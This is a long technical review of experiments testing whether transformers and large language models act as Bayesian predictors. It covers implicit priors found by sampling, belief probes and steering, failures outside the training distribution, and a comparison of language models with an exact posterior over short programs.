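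Aswadi and colleagues overstate the case when they write that comparing predictions cannot establish a network's prior or show that it updates by Bayes' rule. A network's predictions on all contexts determine which sequences it generates, and so determine everything the sampler returns. Sampling distinguishes the two-coin predictor from the uniform one because it runs the network on contexts of hundreds of flips. Sampling sequences of only 21 flips could not distinguish the uniform prior from the 11 coins. The advantage of sampling is that it turns behaviour on long contexts into a prior that a researcher can inspect without a list of candidate priors to compare.

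### What the samples showed

Aswadi and colleagues used a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases to generate 1,000 sequences of 450 flips from an empty context. The estimated prior was close to flat. After a context of 32 flips with 5 ones, the estimated posterior was close to the exact posterior.

They then trained transformers on limited sets of tasks. The table shows what the samples matched when the sets were very small.

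| Task | Training tasks | Implicit prior | Posterior, context from a training task | Posterior, context from a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns, 12 colours | 8 | training tasks | memorising predictor | memorising predictor |
| Regression, 8 weights | 8 | training tasks | memorising predictor | neither predictor |
| Markov chains, 10 symbols | 4 | training tasks | memorising predictor, less closely | memorising predictor, less closely |

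With more training tasks, the implicit posterior moved towards that of the generalising predictor in all three families, which reproduces the task-diversity threshold. For urns, sampling revealed this change after contexts of 16 balls, where the usual direct comparison of predictions did not.

Estimates of the implicit prior were less informative at high task diversity. Thousands of tasks drawn from the full prior are distributed much like the full prior, so the estimates could hardly show whether a network had learned those tasks or the full prior.

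### When the samples can mislead

A trained network only approximates the exact predictor, so the sequences it generates need not be exchangeable. Statisticians have proved that conditions weaker than exchangeability are enough for independent draws such as coin flips. One condition is that the network's predictions form a martingale, meaning that generating one more symbol leaves the prediction unchanged on average.

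The exact coin predictor meets this condition. After heads, heads, tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.6. The prediction rises to 4/6 if the next flip is heads and falls to 3/6 if it is tails, so the expected next prediction is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as the current one. Even weaker conditions allow the two to differ, as long as the difference shrinks toward zero as flips accumulate.

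Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their networks. They report that TabPFN, a large network for tabular data trained with Müller and colleagues' method, violates the martingale condition. Tests of one weaker condition on TabPFN were inconclusive because they needed too many samples. Aswadi and colleagues know of no comparable set of weaker conditions for Markov chains.

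They argue that agreement with a known reference is evidence that the samples can be trusted. This is reasonable, since a broken sampler would be unlikely to reproduce the eight training tasks by accident. A mismatch is harder to interpret. For regression on a new task, they say that either the network departs from both reference posteriors or the conditions the sampler requires don't hold, and they cannot tell which.

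A mixed prior that gives a small probability to tasks outside the training set could also produce such a departure. If a component has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, there is about a three in four chance that it won't appear in 3,000 samples. It could still dominate the posterior after a context that none of the eight training tasks fits.

The method would be most useful on networks whose prior nobody knows in advance, but it is least reliable there because there is no reference to check the samples against.

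Short sequences add further error. In the regression experiments, each sequence ended at 64 examples, the length used in training. Even if a network followed one weight vector perfectly, least squares on 64 examples would typically miss each weight by about 0.07. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, control for this error by running the same sampler on the exact predictor, whose prior is known, so any discrepancy there must come from the sampler.

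### One function, several algorithms

Even if we knew a network's implicit prior, we would not know how the network calculates its predictions. For coins with up to 20 flips, the add-one rule gives the same predictions as a table with 231 entries, one for each possible pair of counts of heads and tails. Reweighting a grid of possible biases after every flip gives nearly the same predictions, and a finer grid can make the error as small as desired. Only the grid method explicitly represents a posterior.

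Ridge regression allows a similar choice. A program can calculate the posterior mean (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y** by inverting the matrix. It can also process the examples one at a time and update a mean and covariance after each. A third way is gradient descent, which starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce

‖**y** − Xw‖² + σ²‖w‖²

The minimum of this expression is the posterior mean, but gradient descent gets there without ever computing the posterior's covariance.

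In the earlier example with one weight, a noise variance of 0.25 and the single observation x = 1, y = 1, the posterior mean is 0.8. With a suitable step size, gradient descent gives 0.5, 0.688, 0.758, 0.784 and 0.794 in its first five steps. If a network stopped after two steps but had the correct variance, its KL divergence from the exact prediction at a new input of 2 would be 0.024 nats. The regression transformer of Agarwal and colleagues had an average divergence of 0.034 nats on its own task, so a network could match the exact prediction that closely with a very incomplete calculation.

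Aswadi and colleagues cite *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, a 2023 study of in-context linear regression by Akyürek and colleagues, for the view that transformers perform implicit gradient descent. Baker and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a posterior over tasks describes transformers well. The two citations are compatible because gradient descent on the ridge objective converges to the posterior mean.

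Researchers can try to distinguish algorithms by their errors. Suppose that there are two weights and that the inputs vary much more in one coordinate than in the other, so that XᵀX is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1. With a noise variance of 0.25 and a step size of 1/10.25, gradient descent finds the first weight in one step but covers only 29% of the distance to the second in ten. Matrix inversion doesn't have this problem, so a network that errs mainly on the second weight is more likely to be using a few steps of an iterative method. This test is harder to apply to a network that closely matches the exact posterior, because there are fewer errors to examine.

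*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with several families of algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models whose tables the predictor did not know, using contexts of up to 4,096 symbols. No single family matched the language models throughout. Three remained plausible, and the paper proved that a transformer can implement each of them, so the architecture does not rule any of them out.

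A single layer with one attention head was enough for a small transformer trained on one hidden Markov model with three states. Its attention concentrated on recent symbols, and its output weights were almost the same as those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. Such a predictor adds up a separate contribution from each recent symbol and does not carry a belief about the hidden state from one step to the next. It can do well because old symbols carry little information about the current state. This comparison used accuracy and weights, so it does not show that a window of eight symbols would match an exact filter to within a thousandth of a bit.

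### Layers, heads and keys

The network's internals might identify the algorithm if its outputs cannot. Agarwal and colleagues removed parts of their permutation transformer and found that removing any one of its six layers raised its entropy error more than tenfold. Among the attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer), one in the first layer mattered far more than any other.

These removals show that the predictions depend on those parts, but not what the parts compute. A network that follows the short rule for permutations must also identify which outputs have appeared, and removing the head that does this would be just as damaging. Later layers are also trained to use the results of earlier ones, so deleting a layer can cause errors unrelated to its role. A removal would be more informative if the researchers predicted a specific mistake in advance. For example, if a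 head marks used outputs, removing it should return probability to those outputs and leave the predictions for repeated inputs intact.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined the network's keys, the vectors that attention compares with a query to determine which positions to read. They describe the first layer's keys as a nearly perpendicular set of axes for the hypotheses. The average absolute cosine between two keys was 0.052, where 0 means perpendicular. They report that this is 37% lower than the 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions.

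The figure given for random vectors is too high. A later paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), gives the correct formula for random vectors in d dimensions, √(2/(πd)), which is 0.058 for d = 192. The trained keys are therefore only about 10% closer to perpendicular than random vectors. For the hidden Markov transformer, which has width 256, the formula gives 0.050. If its keys also have that width, they are further from perpendicular than random vectors, because their reported average is 0.061.

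The figure of 0.082 may come from an untrained network, since passing random symbol vectors through a random key matrix of this size gives an average overlap of about 0.081. If so, training reduced the overlap by 37%, but mostly by removing overlap that the random matrix had added. Nearly perpendicular keys also help in any task where a network must tell symbols apart, including plain lookup, so they are weak evidence of Bayesian inference.

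By the end of training, the outputs of the attention layers lay along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior predictive. For new inputs in the permutation task, that entropy depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, so a simple counter would produce the same ordering. The curve also cannot encode the whole posterior, because two contexts with different used outputs can have the same entropy.

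In the Mamba network trained on hidden Markov models, the final layer's states formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as the network discovering the structure of the belief space. If the hidden state was the training target, as the error scores suggest, the clusters are less surprising, because any network that must output one of five answers needs to separate them before its output.

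### Reading beliefs from a network's activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the posterior itself in a transformer's activations. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states. For every input, they calculated the exact belief, which is the posterior probability of each state. They then fitted a linear probe, a linear map from the activations to these beliefs.

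The exact beliefs, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. The probe recovered this pattern closely, even when Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern disappeared, so the probe was not simply fitting the pattern to arbitrary data.

This goes beyond reading the entropy, which is a single number. But in Mess3, the probabilities of the three possible next symbols determine the belief. A network that predicts well must therefore contain the same information in some form, so finding it adds little evidence beyond the good match in predictions.

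A stronger test uses a different process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Some of the 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state imply the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits. The network represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to see this. This is evidence that the network represents more about the hidden state than it needs to predict the next bit, which comparing single predictions could not have shown.

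Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly, even though its beliefs are not linearly readable. Exact prediction therefore does not require a linear representation of the posterior.

A probe may be able to read the posterior from a network that doesn't use it. For coin sequences of a fixed length, the posterior mean is a linear function of the number of heads. A linear probe can therefore find the posterior mean in any network that represents this count linearly, even if the network uses the count only to look up an answer in a table.

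### From reading to steering

A researcher can test whether a network uses a belief it represents by changing that belief and checking whether the output changes to match. Exact-posterior tasks suit this test because the correct output for the new belief is known. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran it on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues trained. They compared three ways of finding the directions in activation space that represent the belief: ordinary linear regression, regression with a penalty on large weights, and a direct search for directions that steer the output.

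| Method | Squared error in reading the belief | Squared error of the output after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.21 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Steering with the probe that decoded the belief most accurately had almost no effect on the output. Steering with the penalised probe mostly worked, although that probe was about 40 times worse at decoding the belief.

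When the directions are uncorrelated, regression sets the weight on each to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can therefore get a very large weight even if its covariance with the target is tiny. In this network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weights. Collecting more data would not have helped, since Emneby and colleagues had already used every sequence of up to eight symbols. A penalty works because it keeps the divisor from getting close to zero.

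The successful steering is good evidence that the network's output depends on something close to the exact belief. However, the steering changed activations at the final layer, just before the network converts them into predictions. Later positions in a transformer cannot use activations from that layer, so the experiment tests how the network turns a belief into a prediction, not how it updates the belief. A test of updating would change the belief in an earlier layer, feed in more symbols, and check whether the later predictions match those of an exact filter that starts from the changed belief.

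Such a test must specify which time step the edited state belongs to. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) distinguishes the state that emits the symbol being predicted from the state one step earlier. In the two-state example used for filtering, the first state emits "1" with probability 0.8 and persists with probability 0.9. If an edit sets the first state as the one that emits the next symbol, the correct probability of "1" is 0.8. If it sets the first state as the one that emitted the previous symbol, the state may still change, so the correct probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Confusing the two would make a perfect network look wrong by five percentage points.

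Other interventions have found quantities that can be read from a model but have little effect on its behaviour. In their later paper, Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction most closely related to entropy from a layer of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. This disrupted the ordering by entropy but did not cause a proportional loss of Bayesian-like behaviour. They conclude that the direction reflects uncertainty, but the computation does not have to pass through it. Dai and colleagues found that early layers contained information about candidate algorithms, but later computation bypassed this information.

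### Defining "Bayesian" by the outputs

Agarwal and colleagues have a strong defence against these objections. They say that their claim concerns "the input-output function the transformer computes". By this definition, matrix inversion, gradient descent and a lookup table are equally Bayesian if they give the same predictions. The definition is clear and testable, and the log-loss theorem is also about the input-output function.

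A definition based on the internal computation can be too easy to satisfy. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that every transformer with sigmoid activations performs belief propagation, an algorithm that computes probabilities by passing messages between linked variables. The result holds for any weights, including random ones, because the weights define the variables and links. In this sense an untrained transformer is as Bayesian as a trained one, whereas a definition based on outputs separates the two because the untrained transformer's predictions are useless.

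Coppola also proves a converse, that a sigmoid transformer with exact posteriors on all inputs must compute the quantities of belief propagation internally. For the feedforward part, the theorem covers formulas that add two pieces of evidence with adjustable weights and a constant. If the result is correct for all possible evidence, both weights must be 1 and the constant must be 0. The theorem therefore rules out other settings of this design, but it leaves open whether a network of a different design could compute the same posteriors with another algorithm. It also does not cover networks that are only approximately right on a limited set of contexts, like those in the experiments.

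The defence requires Agarwal and colleagues to give up their contrast between inference and heuristics, because a heuristic with the right outputs is Bayesian by their definition. They also need separate evidence for their account of how transformers perform inference, in which the first layer builds a frame of hypotheses and the middle layers eliminate hypotheses from it.

The defence also limits the claim to the contexts the researchers tested. The add-one rule, the 231-entry table and the predictor with 11 stored coins give identical predictions for up to 20 flips. From 21 flips on, only the add-one rule remains exact. The table has no entries, and the 11 coins start to give slightly wrong answers. However many heads come up, the coins never give another head a probability above 0.989.

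## Does the match hold outside the training distribution?

A predictor with 11 stored coins is exact for 20 flips and slightly wrong afterwards, so a match on some contexts does not guarantee a match on others. Training doesn't guarantee it either. At a given position in the sequence, a network's average excess log loss is

Σ P(c) KL(p‖q)

where the sum runs over contexts c, and P(c) is the probability that the training program produces c. If a context has a probability of one in a billion, a network can be wrong by 10 bits there and add only 10⁻⁸ bits to its average loss.

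In long sequences, nearly every individual context is very rare, including those on which networks do well, so the total probability of a group of contexts matters more than the probability of any one context. If a group has total probability P and the network's average excess loss is η, the average KL divergence within the group is at most η/P. With η = 0.001 bits, the average divergence is at most 0.002 bits for a group that makes up half of all contexts. For a group that makes up one context in 10,000, the limit is 10 bits.

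If P(c) is zero, there is no limit, and there may be no correct answer either, because the posterior predictive P(c, y)/P(c) becomes 0/0. Suppose the permutation network receives the pairs A→C and B→C, which no permutation can produce. Spreading probability evenly over the unused outputs would give 1/19 to each of 19 symbols, while the formula based on position assumes that 18 remain. Neither is the Bayesian answer, because Bayes' rule doesn't define one here. The network still outputs probabilities, but they depend on its architecture and on how it generalises from other contexts. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, likewise note that such values are "not identified by the pretraining distribution alone".

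### Three kinds of shift

Researchers often use "new tasks" for three different tests. Suppose that a network trains on coins whose biases are uniform between 0 and 0.5.

| Test | Example | What exact Bayesian prediction implies |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same prior | a fresh bias between 0 and 0.5 | the lowest possible expected loss |
| Tasks from a shifted prior | biases between 0.05 and 0.15 only | an extra loss of at most 2.3 bits over the whole sequence |
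| Tasks outside the model class | a bias of 0.8 | an extra loss that approaches 0.28 bits on every flip |

Most of the experiments described so far used the first test. In the second, a predictor that used the test prior would do better than one that used the training prior, but by at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits on any sequence. The test prior is five times as dense as the training prior between 0.05 and 0.15, so the training posterior predictive gives every sequence at least a fifth of the probability that the test posterior predictive gives it. The reference for the network is still the posterior under the training prior, because the network receives no signal that the prior has changed.

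In the third test, the posterior concentrates just below 0.5, the closest bias to the true one that the prior allows. The prediction approaches 0.5 and stays there, however many heads come up. A network that matches Bayes' rule should therefore predict the flips badly, and a researcher who scores it only against the true bias would fault it for behaving as the theory predicts. If the coin landed on its edge, the context would have probability zero under every bias, so the posterior would be undefined.

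A broad enough prior can make shifts of the second kind almost harmless. Cannella and colleagues study the estimation of hidden rates from counts, and one of their training priors generates each distribution of rates from a few random values with random weights. They prove that the exact Bayesian estimator for this prior does nearly as well as an observer who knows the true distribution, for any distribution whose rates stay below a fixed maximum. For a list of n counts, the extra squared error shrinks roughly as 1/n. This guarantee applies to a trained network only if the network is close enough to the exact estimator.

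### Huszár's argument

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, argues in an undated note, *A Research Question*, that the revealing test uses data from outside the model class. Any well-trained predictor looks Bayesian on data from the training mixture. On other data, a network could follow Bayes' rule, do better than it or produce nonsense, and training does little to determine which.

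His example has two coins, one with a 2/3 probability of heads and the other with 1/3. Each training sequence comes from one of them, and the test sequence comes from a fair coin. Every head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and every tail halves them, so the odds after h heads and t tails are 2^(h−t). After 55 heads and 45 tails they are 1,024 to 1, and the exact predictor gives heads a probability of 0.666. Its average log loss on the fair coin is then 0.085 bits per flip higher than if it predicted 1/2.

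An equal mixture of the two coins would predict the fair coin perfectly. The exact predictor starts with that mixture but moves away from it, because it applies Bayes' rule under the assumption that a single coin produced the whole sequence.

In this example the posterior never settles on one coin, although Huszár writes that the posterior contracts to a single component. It never settles because both coins are equally far from fair. The lead of heads over tails drifts at random, so the posterior swings between near certainty of one coin and near certainty of the other. After 1,000 fair flips the lead is typically about 30 in either direction, which gives odds of a billion to one in favor of one coin.

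The example becomes more informative as the context grows. About 1% of training sequences with 100 flips contain between 45 and 55 heads, so training still has some influence on the network's predictions for them. With 1,000 flips, fewer than one sequence in a trillion has between 450 and 550 heads, so a network could predict almost anything for these sequences without measurably affecting its training loss.

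### Less collapse, and answers without a posterior

In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested this in small-scale experiments. They found that transformers were less prone than Bayes' rule to collapse onto a single component of the mixture. They compare this to tempered inference, also called the fractional posterior, which gives the likelihood less than its full weight.

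With an exponent of 0.1, the odds after 55 heads and 45 tails are only 2 to 1. The predicted probability of heads is then 0.556, and the excess loss is 0.009 bits per flip instead of 0.085. But on the training tasks, after 13 heads in 20 flips, the exact odds are 64 to 1 in favour of the first coin, while the tempered odds are 1.5 to 1. A network that tempered everywhere would therefore have a clearly higher training loss, so a well-trained network can temper only on contexts that are rare in training.

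They also found that transformers can generalise to new combinations of rules even where the posterior is undefined. In a talk on this work, *LLMs, Implicit Bayesian inference and compositional Generalization*, Ujvary (2025) says the tasks involve learning the rules of formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

The group had introduced a test of this kind a year earlier, in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024). They trained networks on languages that combine two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in training, but a network can still obey the first rule by adding one a and stopping.

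Mészáros and colleagues tested five network designs on six languages, with five training runs each. Transformers did best on the four more complex languages, and recurrent designs did best on the two simplest. One of the simple languages requires strings to start with b and contain an even number of a's. On prompts that broke the first rule by starting with a, LSTMs ended with an even number of a's 86% of the time and transformers 45%, where chance was 50%. Transformers scored only 39% on ordinary prompts, so they had not reliably learned the even-number rule. The scores somewhat overstate performance, because the team reported the highest accuracies and scored only completions that the network had ended itself.

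Ujváry and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference, even in a generalised form, cannot account for this behaviour if it relies on the training data alone. That condition matters because a slightly wider prior would explain the behaviour. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of one in a million to a second language, in which the a's and b's are equal in number but can come in any order. This adds at most 0.0000014 bits to the log loss on each training sequence. After "bbaab", only the second language remains possible, so the posterior is well defined and the predictor balances the letters.

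The same idea applies to the coins. If a fair coin has a prior probability of one in a million, it becomes as probable as the other two coins combined after about 235 evenly split flips. The finding therefore counts against Bayes' rule with the training mixture as the prior, but not against Bayes' rule with some other priors that also fit the training data.

Mészáros and colleagues propose a theory of this kind, with a prior that favours simple rules. For the language where the a's come first, they observed that a transformer initially learned a larger set of strings that obey the easier rule, and only later narrowed it to the language. Their companion paper, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, suggests instead that transformers learn general algorithms rather than only fitting the training mixture.

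Another possible explanation is composition. A task with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, but Tong and colleagues point out that a model may still carry out the task as a series of steps that training covered. The errors of the steps add up, so one unreliable step can spoil the result. They assume the steps are given and do not explain how a model would find them.

They also analyse familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions, such as "revert" used to mean "reply". Suppose the instruction favours the wrong task by 10 bits and each example favours the right one by 1 bit. After 20 examples, the right task is ahead by 10 bits. If every example comes with its own misleading instruction worth more than 1 bit, adding examples increases the wrong task's lead. This calculation assumes that the model's response to familiar instructions extends smoothly to unfamiliar ones,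 which Bayes' rule alone does not imply.

### A low average can hide a rare failure

Even a task inside the prior can be badly served if it is rare. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, published in October, prove how badly. Let w be the prior probability of a task, and let η be the network's excess log loss over a whole sequence, averaged over the training mixture. On that task, the exact predictor's total KL divergence from the true probabilities is at most log₂(1/w) bits. For the learned predictor, the limit is

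1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

For example, suppose each sequence has 1,040 binary symbols. One sequence in a million is always the same random-looking string, and the rest are fair coin flips. Fair flips match the first 40 symbols of the string with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so after 40 matching symbols, the exact predictor gives odds of over a million to one that the sequence is this string. Its total loss on the string is about 20 bits.

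A network that never learned the string would predict 1/2 for every symbol and have a loss of 1,040 bits on it. But this failure affects only one sequence in a million, so the network's average excess loss is 0.001 bits per sequence, or about a millionth of a bit per symbol.

Li and Teng show that the η/w term is unavoidable in the worst case. They also prove that the extra error is only of order η when averaged over tasks drawn from the prior, so a model can do very well on average and still fail completely on a rare task. Their theorem does not imply that trained networks concentrate their errors on rare tasks, but training gives them the least opportunity to learn those tasks.

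The same arithmetic applies to published scores. The permutation network of Agarwal and colleagues would have the same average entropy error if it ignored the context on one permutation in 370, or about five in 2,000 test permutations, and was perfect on the rest. Nothing suggests this happened, but only the errors on individual sequences could rule it out.

If the prior shifts so that no task is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the average extra loss compared with the exact predictor for the test prior is at most 1.58 × (log₂ C + Cη) bits. In the earlier coin example, C is 5, so with η = 0.001 the limit is 3.7 bits per sequence.

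A researcher can also lower the limit on a rare task's error by including the task more often in training. If the fixed string made up 1% of the training sequences and the retrained network again reached an average excess of 0.001 bits, the limit on total error for that string would fall from about 1,600 bits to 11.

### Changing the source of the sequences

If exact Bayesian prediction describes a network well, it should also predict how the network fails. Feder and Urbanke tested this in October 2026 by changing the source of the sequences after training. They used 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values, one from each of two separate Markov chains. The code that matched symbols to pairs was the same in every training sequence, unlike in their hidden-code task.

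In one test, they scrambled the 64 labels without telling either the network or the exact predictor. Read with the old code, the two values no longer follow separate chains. The exact predictor can still only fit two separate chains, so it keeps losing whatever information one value carries about the other. For pairs (U, V) followed by (U′, V′), the loss per symbol approaches

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

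where H(· | ·) is the average entropy that remains once the current values are known.

| Source | Predicted limit (bits) | Exact predictor after 1,024 symbols | Transformer after 1,024 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread transitions | 0.966 | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| More concentrated transitions | 2.237 | 2.299 | 2.309 |

The transformer had only two layers, but its loss was within 0.01 bits of the exact predictor's. This is stronger evidence than another match on the training distribution, because training never rewarded the network for failing in this way. They agreed less closely earlier in the sequence. After 32 symbols, the gap for the more concentrated source was 0.209 bits with two layers and 0.062 bits with four.

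In another test, one or both chains switched to new transition tables after 256 symbols. A predictor that assumes a constant source adapts slowly, because it keeps counting the old evidence. Suppose a coin comes up heads in 51 of 256 flips, then changes and comes up heads in 205 of the next 256. The add-one rule now gives heads a probability of 1/2, although the coin's new probability of heads is about 0.8.

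The transformer was just as slow to adapt as the exact predictor. At 1,024 symbols, one new table had raised the transformer's loss by 0.173 bits. Two should therefore have raised it by 0.345 bits, and the measured increase was 0.350 bits. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The transformer's loss also followed the exact predictor's before, during and after the switch, which is stronger evidence.

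Two further tests stayed within the training distribution but isolated particular abilities. When a symbol appears for the first time, the sequence contains no earlier examples of what follows it. In one family of sources, transitions from other symbols provide a clue, and eight-layer networks used it to come within 0.015 bits of the exact predictor. In another family, other symbols provide no clue, and the network's predictions were almost uniform, as they should be.

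The final test measured how much using the order of the symbols improves prediction. A network needs this order to copy an earlier continuation. After 64 symbols from one source, using the order improved the exact predictor's predictions by 0.262 bits and the transformer's by 0.263 bits. When the order carried no information, using it made both slightly worse.

These comparisons use average loss, and Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not show that the network computes a posterior. Ujváry and colleagues found that their transformers departed from Bayes' rule on unfamiliar data, which seems to conflict with Feder and Urbanke's results. But the two groups trained on different mixtures and broke different assumptions, so there is no reason to expect the same result for all data outside the model class.

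### Longer contexts and tempered posteriors

Contexts longer than any in training also lie outside the training distribution, and Agarwal and colleagues' hidden Markov transformer became less accurate on them. In February 2026, Cannella and colleagues proposed the fractional posterior described earlier as an explanation for this loss of accuracy in transformers without information about position. These transformers treat a long list as if it had the training length.

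A proof shows that an ideal estimator of this kind still does well on longer lists, but that its extra error stays at roughly 1/n, where n is the training length, instead of continuing to fall as the test lists get longer. Experiments with networks trained on lists of 512 counts agreed with this, as the error kept falling for a while on longer lists and then levelled off.

This kind of tempering could reduce the collapse in Huszár's example without any special response to unfamiliar data. Suppose a network of this type learns the two coins perfectly from sequences of 20 flips and then receives 105 heads and 95 tails. The exact odds are 1,024 to 1, but the network treats the lead of 10 as a lead of 1, so its odds are 2 to 1. As a fair sequence gets longer, the share of heads approaches 1/2 and so does the network's prediction, while the exact predictor keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3.

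A researcher could separate the two explanations by also testing the fair coin at the training length. The exponent is 1 at that length, so this account predicts the same collapse as Bayes' rule. The account also does not apply directly to most language models, which process text in order and have information about position. For Gaussian-process regression, Kang and colleagues found that normalisation and the number of attention layers affect whether a transformer can handle more examples than it saw in training. Two networks that match the posterior equally well at the training length can therefore behave differently beyond it.

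### When does a failure count against inference?

If a network fails on new tasks from the training prior, the claim that it matches the posterior is false. If it fails on tasks from a shifted prior, whether the claim is false depends on how common those tasks were in training. If they made up 10% of the training sequences and the network loses 2 bits on each, its average excess loss in training must be at least 0.2 bits. A published average of 0.01 bits would then mean that one of the two measurements is wrong. If they made up one in a million sequences, the failure is compatible with almost any published average.

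A failure outside the model class contradicts only a claim that extends beyond that class. The networks of Dalal and colleagues that could recognise rotations of fixed integers but not of reshuffled symbols had not learned a general procedure for model selection, but their match on the integers still holds. If a researcher limits the claim to contexts like those in training and so dismisses failures elsewhere, successes elsewhere, such as balancing the letters after "bbaab", cannot count as evidence for that claim either.

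A failure alone is also weak evidence that the network uses a template. In Huszár's example, a network that predicts 2/3 on a fair coin could be retrieving the nearest stored coin or updating a posterior over both. These two methods give different predictions when the evidence is nearly balanced. As heads' lead over tails grows from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, the exact predictor's probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.556, 0.6 and 0.630, while a network that retrieves the nearest coin would jump to 2/3 at a lead of 1.

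## What does the method show about large language models?

The small networks in the earlier experiments learned their prior from the same program that defines the reference posterior. A language model learned from text, in which coin flips, lists and computer output occur in unknown proportions. The prompt rarely explains how the researcher sampled the task. If the model's prediction differs from the reference, the model may be updating badly or applying Bayes' rule correctly to a different prior.

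Suppose a language model gives heads a probability of 0.7 after heads, heads, tails, heads. The exact answer under a uniform prior is 2/3. But 0.7 is exact under a prior that makes strongly biased coins more likely, which adds half a count to heads and to tails instead of a whole one: (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. One prediction cannot show whether the model made an error under the uniform prior or used a different prior correctly. Some of the tests below still measure the distance from the predictions of one chosen prior, while others look for behaviour that a whole family of priors rules out.

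### A prior over 86 million programs

In August 2026, Ozelim and Zenil compared language models with an exact posterior over short computer programs. The programs run on a tiny machine with a tape of bits and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine has five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, and a pair of brackets that repeat the instructions between them while the current bit is 1. The tape starts with the input, and the output is the content of the cells the head visited. For example, the program "right, flip, left" turns 10 into 11.

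There are 1.5 billion strings of up to 13 instructions, but only 86 million of them have matching brackets. Ozelim and Zenil enumerated them all. A program of L instructions has a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is (L + 1) log₂ 6 rounded up to a whole number of bits. The 6 is there because each position holds one of five instructions or an end marker. A program with one instruction has a weight of 2⁻⁶, and one with three has 2⁻¹¹. In the scored tasks, slow programs also lose some weight.

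A program either reproduces all the examples in the prompt or contradicts one of them, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. The posterior predictive probability of output s for a new input is

(weight of the programs that fit the examples and output s) / (weight of all programs that fit the examples)

If three programs fit, with weights 2⁻⁸, 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻¹¹, and only the first outputs 0, then 0 has probability 8/10.

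Blank cells contain zeros, so the raw prior is biased towards zeros, and an output starts with 1 only 28% of the time. To remove this bias, Ozelim and Zenil swap all zeros and ones in both the input and the output with probability 1/2.

The researchers ran the enumeration on graphics processors with specially written code, so a bug could be mistaken for a failure of the language models. For programs of five instructions, an independent Python implementation reproduced the number of programs behind every output for all 511 inputs of up to eight bits. The researchers also reran a sample of stored programs, compared the exact lists of programs behind each output, and checked that two ways of computing the posterior agreed exactly for up to five examples. A separate audit of the stored answers found two defects in the code that built the datasets.

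On tasks drawn from the prior, the exact predictor's loss fell from 3.99 bits with no examples to about 0.01 bits after eight. A predictor that reuses the frequencies of the outputs shown so far still lost 2.2 bits more than the exact predictor after twelve examples. One that copies the output of the most similar input lost about 13 bits more. The size of these gaps depends on the probability that these two predictors give to every other output. It was set to about one in a billion, so they lose 30 bits whenever one of those outputs is correct. A loss of 13 bits therefore means that copying fails on about 43% of tasks.

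### Accurate answers, distant probabilities

The language models were tested in two ways. In the induction test, the prompt shows inputs and outputs of one hidden program, and the model predicts the output for a new input. In the continuation test, the prompt shows an output bit by bit, and the model assigns probabilities to 0, 1 and the end of the output. For comparison, Ozelim and Zenil used a "keystroke" predictor that assigns each of these three symbols probability 1/3 at every step.

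They ran 105 configurations, many of which were the same model at different numerical precisions. Only 81 runs, covering 46 distinct models, returned the probabilities needed for the comparison. The models included open models with 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI models from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.6 (July 2026).

Three models had the highest accuracy after eight examples, 92%: the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, Grok 4.5, and Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 substituted when Fable 5 refused. The average was 62%, while the exact predictor was always right by the fifth example. But 45 of the 46 models were farther from the exact posterior than the keystroke predictor was, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the other, gpt-oss-20b, was about equally far.

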